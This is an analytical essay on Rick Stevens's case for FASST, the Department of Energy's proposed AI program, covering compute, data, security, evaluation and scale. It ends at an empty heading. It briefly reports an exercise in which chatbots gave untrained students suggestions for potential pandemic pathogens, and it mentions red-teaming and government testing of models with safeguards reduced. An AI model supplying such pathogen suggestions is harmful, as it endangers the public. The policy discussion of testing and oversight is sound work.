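# Rick Stevens's case for FASST, the US Department of Energy's proposed AI program

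## What FASST was and how Stevens came to argue for it

FASST, short for Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology, was a program that the US Department of Energy (DOE) proposed in 2023 to build AI computers, datasets and models at its national laboratories. Rick Stevens, a computer scientist who heads computing at Argonne National Laboratory, helped design it. He wanted the government to train its own large AI models for science, energy and national security, and he told the Senate that this would take an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The Trump administration launched a successor, the Genesis Mission, in November 2025. DOE's *Artificial Intelligence* page describes the mission in similar terms, as a single system joining the laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI.

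### The laboratories and their computers

DOE funds 17 national laboratories, which grew out of the Manhattan Project. They run large shared instruments such as X-ray and neutron sources. Three of them design and maintain nuclear weapons for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a part of DOE.

The laboratories own supercomputers because so much of their work is simulation. A researcher who wants to know how plasma behaves inside a fusion reactor writes the physics down as equations and has a computer solve them at many points in space, one time step after another. *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (2023), a report by Carter, Feddema and colleagues from six of the laboratories, says that increasing the resolution of a three-dimensional simulation tenfold takes a computer ten thousand times as powerful, because it requires ten times as many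 points in each of three directions and ten times as many time steps. DOE has been buying bigger machines for decades for this reason.

Engineers rate the machines by speed. One exaflop is 10^18 arithmetic operations a second, and an exascale computer reaches at least that in the high-precision arithmetic that simulation needs. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the world's first exascale computer in 2022. At 1.1 exaflops, it was faster than the next four machines in the world ranking combined. AI training can use less precise numbers, which the same chips process much faster, so one machine has two ratings. Stevens's figures for FASST use the higher rating, measured in "AI exaflops".

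A foundation model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a large AI model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Software splits the training data into tokens, small pieces such as part of a word in text or part of a measurement in scientific data. The model predicts a token, compares its prediction with the real one and adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that hold what it has learned. It repeats this trillions of times. Stevens estimated at a conference in May 2024 that a model with a trillion parameters would need several months on a ten-exaflop machine to process 20 trillion tokens, according to AIwire's *The Future of AI in Science* (2024). DOE is one of the few organizations that own a computer like that, because of its history with simulation, and this is part of the case for FASST.

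### Stevens's post and his stake

Stevens came to AI through supercomputing. He has worked at Argonne since 1982 and is also a professor at the University of Chicago, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Rick L Stevens*. By 2008 he held his present post, associate laboratory director for computing, environment and life sciences, according to an archived biography, Argonne National Laboratory's *Rick Stevens*. He was then leading Argonne's work on petascale computers. He later led its initiative on exascale computers, which are a thousand times faster, including the collaboration with the manufacturers Intel and Cray on Aurora, Argonne's first exascale machine. Much of his research applies computing to biology, and one of his current projects compares deep-learning models for predicting how cancers respond to treatment.

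Stevens's directorate stood to gain from FASST, which would have paid for new computers and staff at laboratories like his. The proposal came up just as the previous source of such money, the $1.8 billion Exascale Computing Project, was about to end in the summer of 2023. Taylor (2023), in *DOE Labs Pitching Major AI R&D Initiative to Congress*, reported that DOE's computing advisers saw "much anxiety" among its staff about what would come next. Stevens later told those advisers that training FASST's models could "completely consume" both of the DOE Office of Science's exascale computers, so DOE would have to build more if other researchers were to keep their access, according to AIP's *'AI for Science' Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024). The estimate may well be right, and few people were better placed to make it, but it is also an argument for buying more machines like Aurora, the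 one of the two that his directorate runs.

Stevens was open about all this, and his Senate testimony begins with his job title and his part in building the exascale machines. The directorate is also involved in the successor program. In October 2026 its events site listed a hackathon, Argonne National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission* (2026), for research teams that had won Genesis awards.

### From town halls to a proposal

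The laboratories began planning an AI program the way they had begun planning the exascale computing program, with a series of open meetings called town halls. The exascale town halls, held in 2007, were followed by more than ten workshops, then the involvement of the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee (ASCAC), the outside experts who advise DOE's Office of Science on computing, and eventually the program. Nichols (2019), in *AI for Science Town Halls*, described that history to ASCAC in September 2019 while presenting the AI series as a search for "the next big thing". Stevens co-chaired the AI series with Jeffrey Nichols of Oak Ridge and Katherine Yelick of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. *AI for Science* (Stevens, Taylor and colleagues, 2020), a slide deck from the following April, has the heading "What's Next After Exascale".

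There were four AI town halls between July and October 2019. The report on them, Stevens, Nichols and Yelick's *AI for Science* (2020), has 16 chapters. Half cover fields of science or engineering, such as chemistry, fusion and nuclear physics, and half cover computing methods and infrastructure, such as software, hardware and data. Three more meetings followed in 2022. Stevens usually says that more than 1,300 researchers took part, but the sources disagree about which meetings that figure covers. The town hall report gives "more than 1,000" for the four meetings of 2019, ASCAC gives over 1,300 for the same four, and *Testimony of Rick Stevens* (2023) gives over 1,300 for all seven. It is safe to say that well over a thousand people took part. Most of them worked in fields that the program would fund, so the turnout is better evidence of interest among researchers than of support outside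 the research community.

ASCAC's own recommendation carries more weight. A subcommittee led by Tony Hey of Britain's Rutherford Appleton Laboratory, and drawn mostly from universities, reviewed the idea at the Office of Science's request. In September 2020 the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee (2020) recommended a ten-year AI for Science initiative with funding comparable to that of the exascale effort. It divided the work into applications, algorithms and basic research, software, and new hardware, with no category yet for large shared models.

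They were by 2023. The six-laboratory report drew on the 2022 meetings, and Stevens was one of its lead authors, sitting on a program committee with one member from each laboratory. The three weapons laboratories were now among the organizers, and NNSA sponsored the work alongside the Office of Science, which helps explain how "AI for Science" turned into "AI for Science, Energy, and Security". The report also dropped the field-by-field plan and regrouped the work around six things that AI can do:

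| Capability | What it does | A use at DOE |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation models | Draw together knowledge from huge bodies of text and data, and suggest hypotheses | Searching design and test records after a weapon component fails |
| Surrogate models | Imitate a slow simulation in a fraction of the time | A fusion plasma model that runs over 5,000 times faster than the original |
| Property inference and inverse design | Predict a material's properties, or work back from the properties wanted to a material | Energy storage materials |
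| Prediction and control | Model a machine faster than real time in order to steer it | Power grids, reactors, particle accelerators |
| Autonomous discovery | Plan experiments that robots carry out | Chemistry and materials laboratories |
| Programming | Write, translate and speed up code | Moving scientific software to new computers |

Carter and colleagues attributed the change to large language models. In 2019, each field had seemed able to adopt AI at its own pace and benefit from it. Large language models had since shown that one model, trained at great expense, could be adapted to many tasks, whereas a conventional simulation code serves one. The regrouping did much to support the proposal. DOE can fund a small model for each field through ordinary research grants, but a model that serves many fields requires a few very large computers and big teams to use them, both of which the national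 laboratories are organized to supply.

The laboratories proposed an AI initiative before the department did. Stevens took part in a Senate-wide briefing in July 2023, and in August DOE still had no official position on such an initiative (Taylor, *DOE labs pitch major AI R&D initiative to Congress*). On September 7, Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk told a Senate committee that the department was proposing one, called FASST and based partly on the six-laboratory report (Taylor, 2023, *Manchin Seeks to Expand DOE Role in AI Research*). Stevens testified at the same hearing.

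### The four parts

The slides Stevens showed ASCAC in May 2024, *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*, give the fullest account of the design. They divide FASST into four parts.

- **Data.** Staff would collect the laboratories' scientific data, clean it and convert it into tokens.
- **Computing platforms.** DOE would build machines for training models and separate ones for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. Both would be distinct from the supercomputers that scientists already use for simulation.
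- **Models.** Teams would train foundation models for particular fields, some for open science and others for national security.
- **Applications.** Laboratories would adapt those models to hundreds or thousands of specific jobs.

Each part depends on the one before, and Stevens said bluntly that if the data effort fell behind schedule, it would delay everything else. But he said application developers could start immediately with openly available models and switch to DOE's own as these arrived.

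In AIwire's *Argonne's Rick Stevens on Energy, AI, and a New Kind of Science*, Stevens said of the planned models, "Think of them like ChatGPT but they are experts in some specific domain." As one example, he imagined a model that would know the engineering, regulation and even geopolitics of power grids. Together, the interview and the slides show how such a model would move through the program.

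The process would start with text, such as journal articles and law, and technical data on energy systems, one of 15 fields for which Stevens sketched a token target. An exascale-class machine would then spend many months training a model on the tokens. This model, called the "Smart Grid and Infrastructure Model" in the slides, would be grounded in electrical engineering, network optimization and energy system management. Engineers would fine-tune it, meaning train it a little further on a narrower set of examples, for jobs such as planning charging networks for electric cars or preparing the grid for failures. In live use, sensors on the grid would send readings to the model while a digital twin, a simulation of that particular system, ran beside it. New data from the sensors could also go into the next round of training.

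Nobody had built a single model expert in everything about grids when Stevens described one, and he used the phrase "you might imagine." His working example in the same interview was much narrower. Stormer, a weather model, produces a ten-day forecast in minutes, and he wanted grid and wind-farm operators to use forecasts like that to match supply with demand. Stormer is useful, but it is evidence for specialized models, and it was still a guess whether the broader model was possible.

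Stevens's other energy example, reactor licensing, relies more on documents. Getting a construction permit and operating license for a new US reactor can take more than five years. People preparing an application could use a model trained on scientific literature, technical documents and operating data as an adviser, and Stevens thought the same kind of model could help with permits for wind and solar plants. The difficulty is knowing when the model is wrong. He compared such systems to a batter who hits many home runs but also strikes out a lot, and said that models need to estimate how likely each of their answers is to be correct. AIwire reports that he called this a huge area of research, so these uses would have relied on a solution that FASST's designers did not yet have.

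The list of models was unsettled as well. At the May 2024 conference, Stevens described each of the six capabilities as the target for one broad model: "Not many models, not tiny models, not one model for every data set." His ASCAC slides from the same month list 11 models, nearly all tied to a field such as biology, particle physics or the grid. The two schemes would need different data and different teams. Stevens fairly described what he was offering the committee as a "sketch of a plan".

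### His main public statements

- **September 7, 2023, Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee.** Stevens's written testimony argues that commercial AI will not meet DOE's needs and calls for a national effort led by its laboratories.
- **May 2024, ISC 2024, a supercomputing conference.** He presented the six capabilities as targets for broad models and raised the question of who would check the models' answers.
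- **May 29, 2024, ASCAC.** He set out the four parts, with yearly targets for computing power, models and applications and overall figures for data and staff.
- **September 2024, HPC-AI User Forum, a meeting of supercomputer users.** His slides, *Frontier AI for Science, Security and Technology*, retell the proposal's history from the 2019 town halls to DOE's public launch of FASST and a Senate bill to fund AI work at the department.

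## Why Stevens said the government should build its own AI

In his 2023 testimony, Stevens himself raised the obvious objection to FASST, that DOE could use commercial AI models like GPT-4 instead of building its own. He said researchers should use commercial systems "as much as possible" where these were the best tool and their openness was not a problem. But he thought they would fall short on scientific data, reliability and security. In his 2024 ASCAC slides, he added that DOE was the right agency to do the work and that the country was in a race. One can accept some of these premises and reject others, and several of them support buying or hosting AI as much as building it.

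### Companies will not train on scientific data

Stevens told the Senate that commercial systems "will never be deeply trained" on the data that DOE's laboratories manage. That data comes from experiments and simulations in dozens of fields, and he said DOE had thousands of times more of it than the largest models had learned from. In 2024 he also told ASCAC that companies he had talked to were interested in science, but "they can't afford to do it," according to AIP. Helena Fu, who ran DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, said more broadly in Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* that FASST would take on problems the private sector would not or could not invest in.

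Stevens did not name the companies or give the cost. The claim seems odd because the biggest AI companies were already spending more than DOE on computers, though he may have meant that the work would not be profitable. His slides also include a counterexample, since one of the science models he presents as promising is MatterGen, which Microsoft built to design new materials.

Glenn Lockwood, in *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or...*, complained of a confusion in this part of the case. He had left a DOE laboratory and was working on AI infrastructure at Microsoft when he published the post in November 2024 as a personal response to DOE's request for comments. DOE's experts, he wrote, would propose trillion-parameter models for science on one slide and then cite successes with models of a few billion parameters, which take a couple of hours to train. The two have little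 in common:

- **Very large language models.** Lockwood argued that a large general model beats a smaller one tuned to a particular field, and that industry was already training large models at a scale DOE could not match. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in 54 days. He estimated that Frontier would have needed three to six months, with no other work running on it.
- **Small models for one field.** Here he thought DOE's data was its strongest asset. He suggested distillation, in which a company's large model generates high-quality training examples and DOE uses them to train a small model on its own machines.

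By July 2025 Stevens was describing a similar division of labor at TPC25, the conference of the Trillion Parameter Consortium, which he had helped found because he expected ever larger models to transform science. AIwire's *TPC 2025 Session Overview* quotes him as saying that progress in commercial and open models was "challenging all of our assumptions" about how fast AI would develop. He pointed to reasoning models that had reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. BigDATAwire's *TPC25 Provides Glimpse at Future of AI-Powered Science* (2025) reports that he had also given OpenAI's Deep Research a single picture of some chemical structures, and it returned an 18-page review article ten minutes later. DOE had trained none of these models, and general-purpose models have improved a great deal since.

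Stevens also called Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a milestone as the first open model with a trillion parameters. He then sketched a "scientific AI platform" that would put large reasoning models on top of simulation codes, automated laboratories, knowledge graphs and models for particular fields. That design doesn't require DOE to train the reasoning models itself. Argonne National Laboratory says it already offers researchers a range of existing language models on its own computers.

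General models are now good at work with text, mathematics and code, such as reviewing literature, but much of DOE's data is in other forms. In the National Laboratory of the Rockies' *Genesis Mission's AI Driven Research to Strengthen US Grid Supply Chains*, Patrick Emami, who works on models for the Genesis Mission, said that some of the data types his team is trying to combine are "traditionally hard for AI to deal with." A surrogate model also needs output from the simulation it imitates, and for many of DOE's simulations, only the laboratories have that output. According to Power Magazine, DOE plans to use its new machines to train surrogates on its own data and to customize frontier models for science.

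Companies have more reason to want the data than they did in 2023. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, by Jacob Wentz of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains that AI developers are running short of high-quality training data. The laboratories can produce more by simulating things like nuclear reactions and the aging of materials. The Department of Energy (2026), with the company Arcee AI, announced Genesis-Science-1, the department's first open-weight model for scientific research, which means anyone can download its parameters. So Stevens was right that scientific data needed public money and effort, but this is a better argument for preparing data and training specialized models than for building a government rival to GPT.

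### Science needs models that it can check

Stevens's second reason was reliability. Some of DOE's uses for AI involve critical decisions or systems that lives depend on, and he said these require models "whose training data is known" and whose outputs people can validate at scale. Knowing the training data matters because a high test score means little if the model saw the answers in training. An engineer also needs to know whether the data covered the conditions in which a reactor or grid will operate.

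Progress in commercial AI has weakened this premise less. Even Kimi K2 was released without its training data, so a laboratory can run and probe the model but doesn't know what it learned from. Knowing the data would not establish that an answer is right, however. Stevens's slides set goals for trustworthy AI, including reproducible results and compliance with the laws of physics. They then list how to compare models' behavior and how to assess their scientific knowledge as open questions. DOE would have faced those questions even with its own models. The laboratories can also check a commercial model's predictions against experiments, which is often the most important test.

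Outside scientists could inspect FASST's training data only if DOE released it. Public Knowledge's *Public Comment on Request for Information* (2024) supported DOE as leader of the program and asked it to release the weights of its science and energy models so that independent researchers could audit them. To address security concerns, the advocacy group proposed phased releases and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, also answered DOE's request for comments. It wanted FASST's work to be "public" by default, including unclassified datasets, figures on energy and water use, and ideally the models' training data. It also asked DOE to buy from startups where possible, so that the program would not entrench the largest technology companies.

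Stevens had offered some of this. He expected the scientific community to use some of DOE's models widely while others stayed in secure environments, and he told senators that small businesses and students should have access to the open ones. Some models are hard to place in either category, because a chemistry model that is good at designing polymers may also be good at designing poisons. Neither Stevens nor the two groups said exactly which models DOE should restrict.

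### Classified work needs models inside secure facilities

Stevens wanted "the most powerful AI models in secure enclaves" for national security work and for sensitive research, such as studying the dangers of other developers' models. Weapons designers do need secure models, because they cannot type classified information into a public chatbot, but that doesn't mean the government has to build the models itself.

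In 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network and installed OpenAI's reasoning models on it. Researchers at all three weapons laboratories share the machine, and its uses include studying how plutonium ages, according to NNSA (2025). The agency also said that staff across the national laboratories were regularly using OpenAI's models for hundreds of applications in science and national security. This is the arrangement that Stevens's premise requires, with a model supplied by a commercial developer.

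The remaining reason is training on classified data, which Axios described DOE as uniquely positioned to do. In the same article, Divyansh Kaushik, a vice president at the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies, warned that if DOE alone housed such models, adversaries might gain "a single point of attack to extract classified data." Agencies normally protect secrets by keeping them apart and showing each only to people who need it. Training could put material from many projects into one set of parameters, and an intruder who copied the parameters, or just queried the model, might get at all of it. A commercial model on a classified machine carries less of this risk because its parameters contain no secrets when it is installed.

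Kaushik called FASST "arguably the most important AI initiative yet from the Biden administration," but concluded that it would need advanced cybersecurity, with protections designed in from the start. DOE could also train a separate model for each body of secrets, though each model would then learn from less data.

Working with companies has its own dangers. Wentz warned that every new partner gives attackers another way in, and that they will target the one with the weakest security. He also warned that if a foreign intruder went after a company's AI secrets on systems close to nuclear weapons work, the US government might mistake this for an attack on the weapons program and retaliate more strongly than it would for theft. It is not obvious whether spreading the risk across partners is safer than concentrating it, as Stevens's plan would have done.

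Critics also questioned the laboratories' own security. At the 2023 hearing, senators asked how well DOE screened Chinese nationals who worked at the laboratories. Lockwood called the established ways of using scientific supercomputers "outdated, insecure, and inefficient" and urged DOE to adopt the security and login systems that commercial computing already had. He gave no examples of poor security, and he seems to have meant shared research machines more than classified ones. Still, a program that linked the laboratories' data would have had to fix such weaknesses first.

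### DOE has the data, computers and staff

In Rev's transcript of the 2023 hearing, *Senate Committee Hearing on AI and U.S. Competitiveness*, Stevens calls DOE "the only agency that can do this," with all the resources "under one roof." In his slides, he credits it with the most capable scientific computers, the largest output of scientific data in the world and the largest scientific workforce in the free world. He told ASCAC that the only thing DOE had lacked was a mandate.

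As a comparison with other government agencies, this is persuasive. Lockwood's objection was that the relevant comparison was with industry. With exascale computing, DOE had set the direction and manufacturers had followed. In AI, he wrote, DOE "now finds itself having to jump on a train that is already moving." He gave several reasons for thinking so:

- **Buying power.** Nearly half of Nvidia's revenue in a recent quarter came from four customers, each of which bought more than DOE's computing programs could. Chipmakers therefore design for those customers.
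- **Speed.** Oak Ridge took four years to get from hundreds of petaflops to an exaflop. Microsoft took less than two. The AI company xAI and Nvidia got an exascale machine from its first rack to its first job in under three weeks.
- **Incentives.** DOE researchers advance by publishing papers and winning grants, whereas engineers at AI companies advance by shipping products, so the two would struggle to work on the same project.

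Lockwood wanted DOE to assume by default that industry's way of working was right and to justify any exceptions. For example, scientists who said they needed high-precision arithmetic should first ask what they could achieve with the lower precision of AI chips. He also thought DOE would have to become a "helper" to AI companies, which had little need for its money.

Lockwood's employer stood to gain if DOE relied more on industry, much as Stevens's laboratory stood to gain from FASST. Lockwood said the opinions were his own, and parts of his post would not help a sales pitch, including a long explanation of why AI companies might not want DOE's business. His figures on speed and buying power are hard to dispute. They are strong evidence against the idea that DOE could lead in building large general models, but much weaker evidence against the idea that it could provide data and scientific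 expertise.

Even the resources DOE had were less unified than "under one roof" suggests. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government Industry Partnership Model*, Tourassi, an Oak Ridge leader, explains that supercomputers, datasets and AI models are often scattered across laboratories. Oak Ridge is now leading work on the American Science Cloud, which is meant to connect them. Wentz noted that much of the archived data is raw or unstructured. DOE owned the data in 2023, but it still had years of work to do before it could train a model on most of it.

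### The leader in AI will lead in science and security

Stevens told the Senate that the country ahead in AI for science would also be ahead in making discoveries, and he said much the same of energy and national security. He told ASCAC that the competition had three blocs: the Western democracies and friends such as Japan; the "semi-aligned petrostates," whose plans he found hard to read but which were "going to put a ton of money into AI"; and the adversaries, Russia and China. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside DOE's Genesis Mission to Power AI-Driven Science*, he again cites global competition as a reason for urgency, this time about FASST's successor.

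Stevens cited estimates that China's public investment in AI was between $2 billion and $9 billion a year and could reach $26 billion by 2026, though he acknowledged that hard numbers were difficult to obtain. Senator Joe Manchin, who chaired the hearing, compared the $26 billion with about $3.3 billion a year from the US government. But Manchin spoke only of Chinese "investments," without saying how much was public, so the gap between the two governments may have been much smaller than his comparison suggested.

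Stevens's argument also leaves a gap between leading in AI and leading in science. In his slides, he called the United States "the clear leader in commercial AI." If that were enough to lead in science, the country would already have had what he was asking for. His argument therefore also depends on AI for science being a separate contest that companies would not win for the country, which in turn depends on his premise about scientific data. His praise for Kimi K2, a Chinese company's model that scientists anywhere can download, further complicates the argument. When such models are available, a country can benefit from AI in science without having trained the best one, provided that its scientists have the data, laboratories and skill to use them.

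Stevens complained to ASCAC that the US government had concentrated on "mitigating AI risks rather than exploiting advantage." But he took the risks seriously, warning in his testimony that a small group working in secret with powerful enough AI could develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. In his slides, he added autonomous weapons and nuclear proliferation to the list and explained why the danger could spread quickly.

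Training a model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a trillion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. That is just over the 10^26 at which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report a model to the government. But Stevens noted that developers were getting the same capability from smaller models by using better data, and were also looking for designs that need less computation. If they could halve both the parameters and the tokens, the total would fall to a quarter, about 3 × 10^25, and an equally capable model would not have to be reported. This weakens any safety policy that relies on powerful models needing a lot of computation.

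At the hearing, Manchin described an exercise in which students without scientific training got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. He asked how to put the cat back in the box. "I don't think we can put it back in the box," Stevens replied. He said everyone would soon have a powerful AI assistant, and the government had to learn to detect and limit the harm. Anna Puglisi, a former counterintelligence officer who also testified, pointed out that causing mass harm requires a great deal of biology beyond having a pathogen's sequence. Her point concerns how soon such an attack might come, not Stevens's worry that the tools will keep improving.

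### DOE as a judge of other developers' models

To address these risks, Stevens proposed that DOE also act as a "trusted neutral party," assessing models built by others and passing its methods on to regulators. He told senators that more than 1,000 large language models were circulating in the United States and over 100 in China. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had a framework for managing AI risk, but it relied on human evaluators, and he said that would not scale. DOE would use supercomputers and other AI systems to test models automatically until it could say that a given model "doesn't know how to build a pandemic."

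He also wanted basic research on alignment, which means getting a model to act reliably in line with human values. "Companies don't know how to do it, labs don't know how to do it," he said. This is also a problem for automated testing, because the AI systems doing the assessing would need to be reliable too.

NNSA was already evaluating and red-teaming models in 2024 under Biden's order, but by 2026 other agencies had the leading roles. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is the government's main point of contact for companies on testing. Its *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, reports more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and experts from across the government can take part, including in classified settings. An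 executive order of June 2026 set up a separate classified assessment of hacking ability, in which the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as the most dangerous. The White House finalized the voluntary tests of hacking ability in August (Stanciuc 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

DOE's part is more specialized. Los Alamos has worked with OpenAI to improve AI safety and assess its models' reasoning, and NNSA lists guardrails against biological threats as a subject for research on Venado. This work is useful but falls well short of the automated screening of thousands of models that Stevens described.

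It is doubtful that DOE could have been neutral in evaluating companies' models. Stevens had a fair argument that regulators need expertise from outside the industry they regulate, and people who have trained large models know better where to look for problems. DOE doesn't sell chatbots, and it knows things about nuclear weapons that companies are not allowed to know, so it would be a credible judge of whether a model reveals weapons secrets. It would be much less credible in comparing its own chemistry model with a company's, or in judging a company whose models its laboratories depend on.

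The NSA's new role has drawn a similar objection. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the June order for letting the agency's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. Its author, Mingyan Liu, proposes that federally funded research centers assess the models, because they take no money from the developers and have no stake in the result, whereas a laboratory that builds frontier models does have one.

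Stevens now directs ModCon, a consortium of all 17 Department of Energy (DOE) laboratories, industry and universities that develops models for the Genesis Mission. DOE's *ModCon AIExpo* (2026) lists evaluation and safety among the consortium's products, alongside tools for self-improving models. ModCon should test its own models, as any responsible developer does. To judge other developers' models, DOE would need a separate team that did not answer to the people building its own. Stevens's testimony and slides do not propose such a team.

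## How large a program Stevens proposed

Stevens gave ASCAC no cost estimate when he presented FASST in May 2024, but he put numbers on most other parts of the program. His slides set targets for data, computing and staff, and list what FASST would deliver in each fiscal year from 2026 (which began in October 2025) to 2030.

| Fiscal year | AI hubs | Foundation models trained | Applications | AI exaflops | Active users |
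|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 2027 | 9 | 6 | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 2028 | 12 | 8 | 30 | 200 | 5,000 |
| 2029 | 12 | 10 | 40 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 2030 | 12 | 12 | 60 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

The slides do not define a hub. In his Senate testimony, Stevens had described a network of AI research clusters run jointly by laboratories, universities and companies, which is probably the same idea. The exaflop figures look like running totals. The models listed for the last two years are "updated" ones, so the column counts rounds of training rather than 39 separate models.

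Each year's models would go into service the following year. This delay is consistent with what Stevens had told the Senate: a team needs months to train a model, many more to refine and evaluate it, and still more to produce versions for specific purposes. The figures for 2028 are inconsistent, since the plan includes only eight models that year but has the 2029 hubs running ten of them.

### A thousand trillion tokens

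Stevens wanted 1,000 trillion tokens in five years. He put the training data of both GPT-4 and Llama 3 at about 15 trillion, so FASST would have prepared roughly 67 times as much. He divided the total among 15 fields:

| Trillions of tokens | Fields |
|---|---|
| 100 each | Accelerators, cosmology, fusion energy, manufacturing, reactors |
| 90 | Climate |
| 80 each | Nuclear physics, particle physics |
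| 63 | Energy systems |
| 60 | Materials |
| 42 | Mathematics |
| 35 each | Biology, chemistry |
| 12 | Codes for supercomputers |
| 3 | Computer science |

Very little of this could have come from written text. A hundred million scientific papers of 10,000 tokens each would supply only one trillion. The rest would have to come from measurements and simulations, of which Stevens said DOE had many hundreds of petabytes, or from synthetic data, which computers generate for training. His plan adds synthetic data from 2029. Mathematics would presumably need a lot of it, because mathematicians have written far fewer than 42 trillion tokens.

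Turning measurements into tokens is slow work. Argonne has tried it on a small scale for AuroraGPT, its project to build a language model for science. Thakur (2025), in *AuroraGPT*, explained that language models need text, so the team turns raw records into short narratives. Filling in a template for every record produces text so repetitive that the model memorizes it. The team therefore has another language model write the narratives, and must instruct it to stick to the facts in the record and include every field. The right narrative also depends on its purpose, because a virologist and a geneticist would want different descriptions of the same data.

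This helps explain why Stevens called data preparation "labor and inference intensive" and expected only 100 trillion tokens in the first few years. The other 900 trillion would have had to arrive near the end. The comparison with GPT-4 is also less impressive than it sounds, because a model may learn much less from a trillion tokens of similar sensor readings than from the same amount of varied prose.

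### Why the existing computers were too small

Stevens wanted 200 AI exaflops for training, at a few sites, and another 200 for inference, spread over about ten. His rule of six operations per parameter per token shows where the training figure comes from. Two of the six are the multiplication and addition that use a parameter to make a prediction, and the other four go into working out how to adjust it. A trillion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens needs 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which translates into computers as follows:

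- At a sustained 10 exaflops, or 10^19 operations a second, one such model takes 1.2 × 10^7 seconds, about 139 days.
- Ten such models need 1.2 × 10^27 operations. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so training all ten in a year takes about 38 sustained exaflops.

Sustained speed is the average speed a machine delivers over the whole run, and it is always well below the peak. Chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and when one fails, the run may have to restart from the last saved copy of the model. Thakur describes another kind of interruption, when the model's error suddenly jumps and the team has to return to a copy saved before the jump.

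Aurora has 10,624 nodes with six graphics processors (GPUs) each, according to *AERIS* (2025), a paper on an Earth-system model trained on the machine. Each GPU can reach 458 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic, which gives Aurora a peak of about 29 exaflops. If it sustained a third of that, it would be roughly the 10-exaflop machine in the calculation. Lockwood's estimate that Frontier would need three to six months to train Llama 3.1 implies that Frontier would sustain two to five exaflops. Together, the two machines could then train three or four trillion-parameter models a year if they did nothing else. Stevens wanted about ten, so by these estimates FASST would need more computing power than the two machines he warned it could "completely consume".

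The 200 exaflops for training look reasonable by the same arithmetic. Sustaining 38 exaflops at a third of peak speed requires a peak of about 115, and the rest would go to trial runs, failed runs and fine-tuning. Stevens described 200 as ten times the existing exascale capacity for AI. That implies a baseline of 20, which is less than Aurora's 16-bit peak, so he may already have allowed for some lost time.

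But the example uses only 20 trillion tokens per model. If FASST trained a trillion-parameter model for each field on all of that field's tokens, the training would take 6 × 10^27 operations in total. Finishing within a year would require 190 sustained exaflops, or about 570 at peak. The 1,000 exaflops planned for 2030 would have been enough to train on all the targeted data in that time, but the computers planned for 2028 would not.

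Long inputs would require still more computation. In his September 2024 slides, Stevens gave a fuller version of the rule, in which each token takes 6N + 12LHQT operations. N is the number of parameters, L the number of layers in the model, H the number of attention heads in each layer (the parts that relate one token to another), Q the size of each head and T the number of tokens the model considers at once. For a trillion-parameter model with 120 layers and an H times Q of 25,000, the second term adds about 5 percent to the first when T is 8,000, but is six times as large as the first when T is a million. A model reading long genomes or sensor records could therefore need several times as much computation as the simple rule gives, unless its designers found a more efficient form of attention.

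He also wanted to fit 1,000 exaflops into 100 megawatts, or ten trillion operations per joule. In his testimony he had proposed research to improve performance per watt a hundredfold in ten years. Chipmakers have been improving efficiency quickly anyway. Ian Buck, a vice president at Nvidia, said in the company's *Powering the Next American Century* that performance per watt had risen 25-fold between its last two generations of chips, though figures like this usually depend partly on a switch to lower-precision arithmetic.

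### Staff, applications and users

Stevens estimated that FASST would need about 2,000 more staff. Developing and evaluating each model would take around 100 people, so ten models would occupy half of the new staff. In the slides, much of the rest of the work is engineering, under a project structure that would keep hundreds of activities on schedule. For comparison, he showed ASCAC the names of the 327 people who developed Llama 3. He had also told the Senate that leading AI groups had about 1,000 researchers and developers working on a small number of systems. A hundred people per model is a small team by these standards, though the FASST teams would have shared data and software.

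Two thousand people is a lot for the laboratories. Argonne had 3,900 employees and a budget of $1.3 billion, according to *ANL History and the Big Picture AI Landscape* (Stevens, 2024). That is about $330,000 per employee, including the cost of running its buildings and instruments. At that rate, FASST's staff would have cost about $670 million a year, not counting the purchase of computers.

The plan's figures for use of the models are the least consistent. One slide sets a target of 100 applications, but the yearly plan reaches only 60 by 2030. Another slide mentions hundreds or thousands of uses, which may be because one application could serve many uses. The figures of 60 and 100 conflict unless the target of 100 was for a later year.

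The gap in the number of users is larger. The yearly plan ends with 20,000, but AIP reported that Stevens told the committee DOE should be able to support "something like 200,000" researchers a day. He based that figure on the laboratories' staff and the outside scientists who use their facilities. He may have meant the plan as a first stage and 200,000 as the eventual demand.

For ordinary questions, the tenfold difference might not matter much. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it produces, so a trillion-parameter model needs about 2 × 10^12 operations per token. If 200,000 people shared 200 exaflops at once, each would have a petaflop, enough in theory for 500 tokens a second. Even a tenth of that is faster than anyone reads. But Stevens also wanted models to run experiments and analyze large simulations, and a single researcher could use a great deal of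 computing that way. For that work, DOE would need to know whether to plan for 20,000 people or 200,000.

### The Manhattan Project comparison

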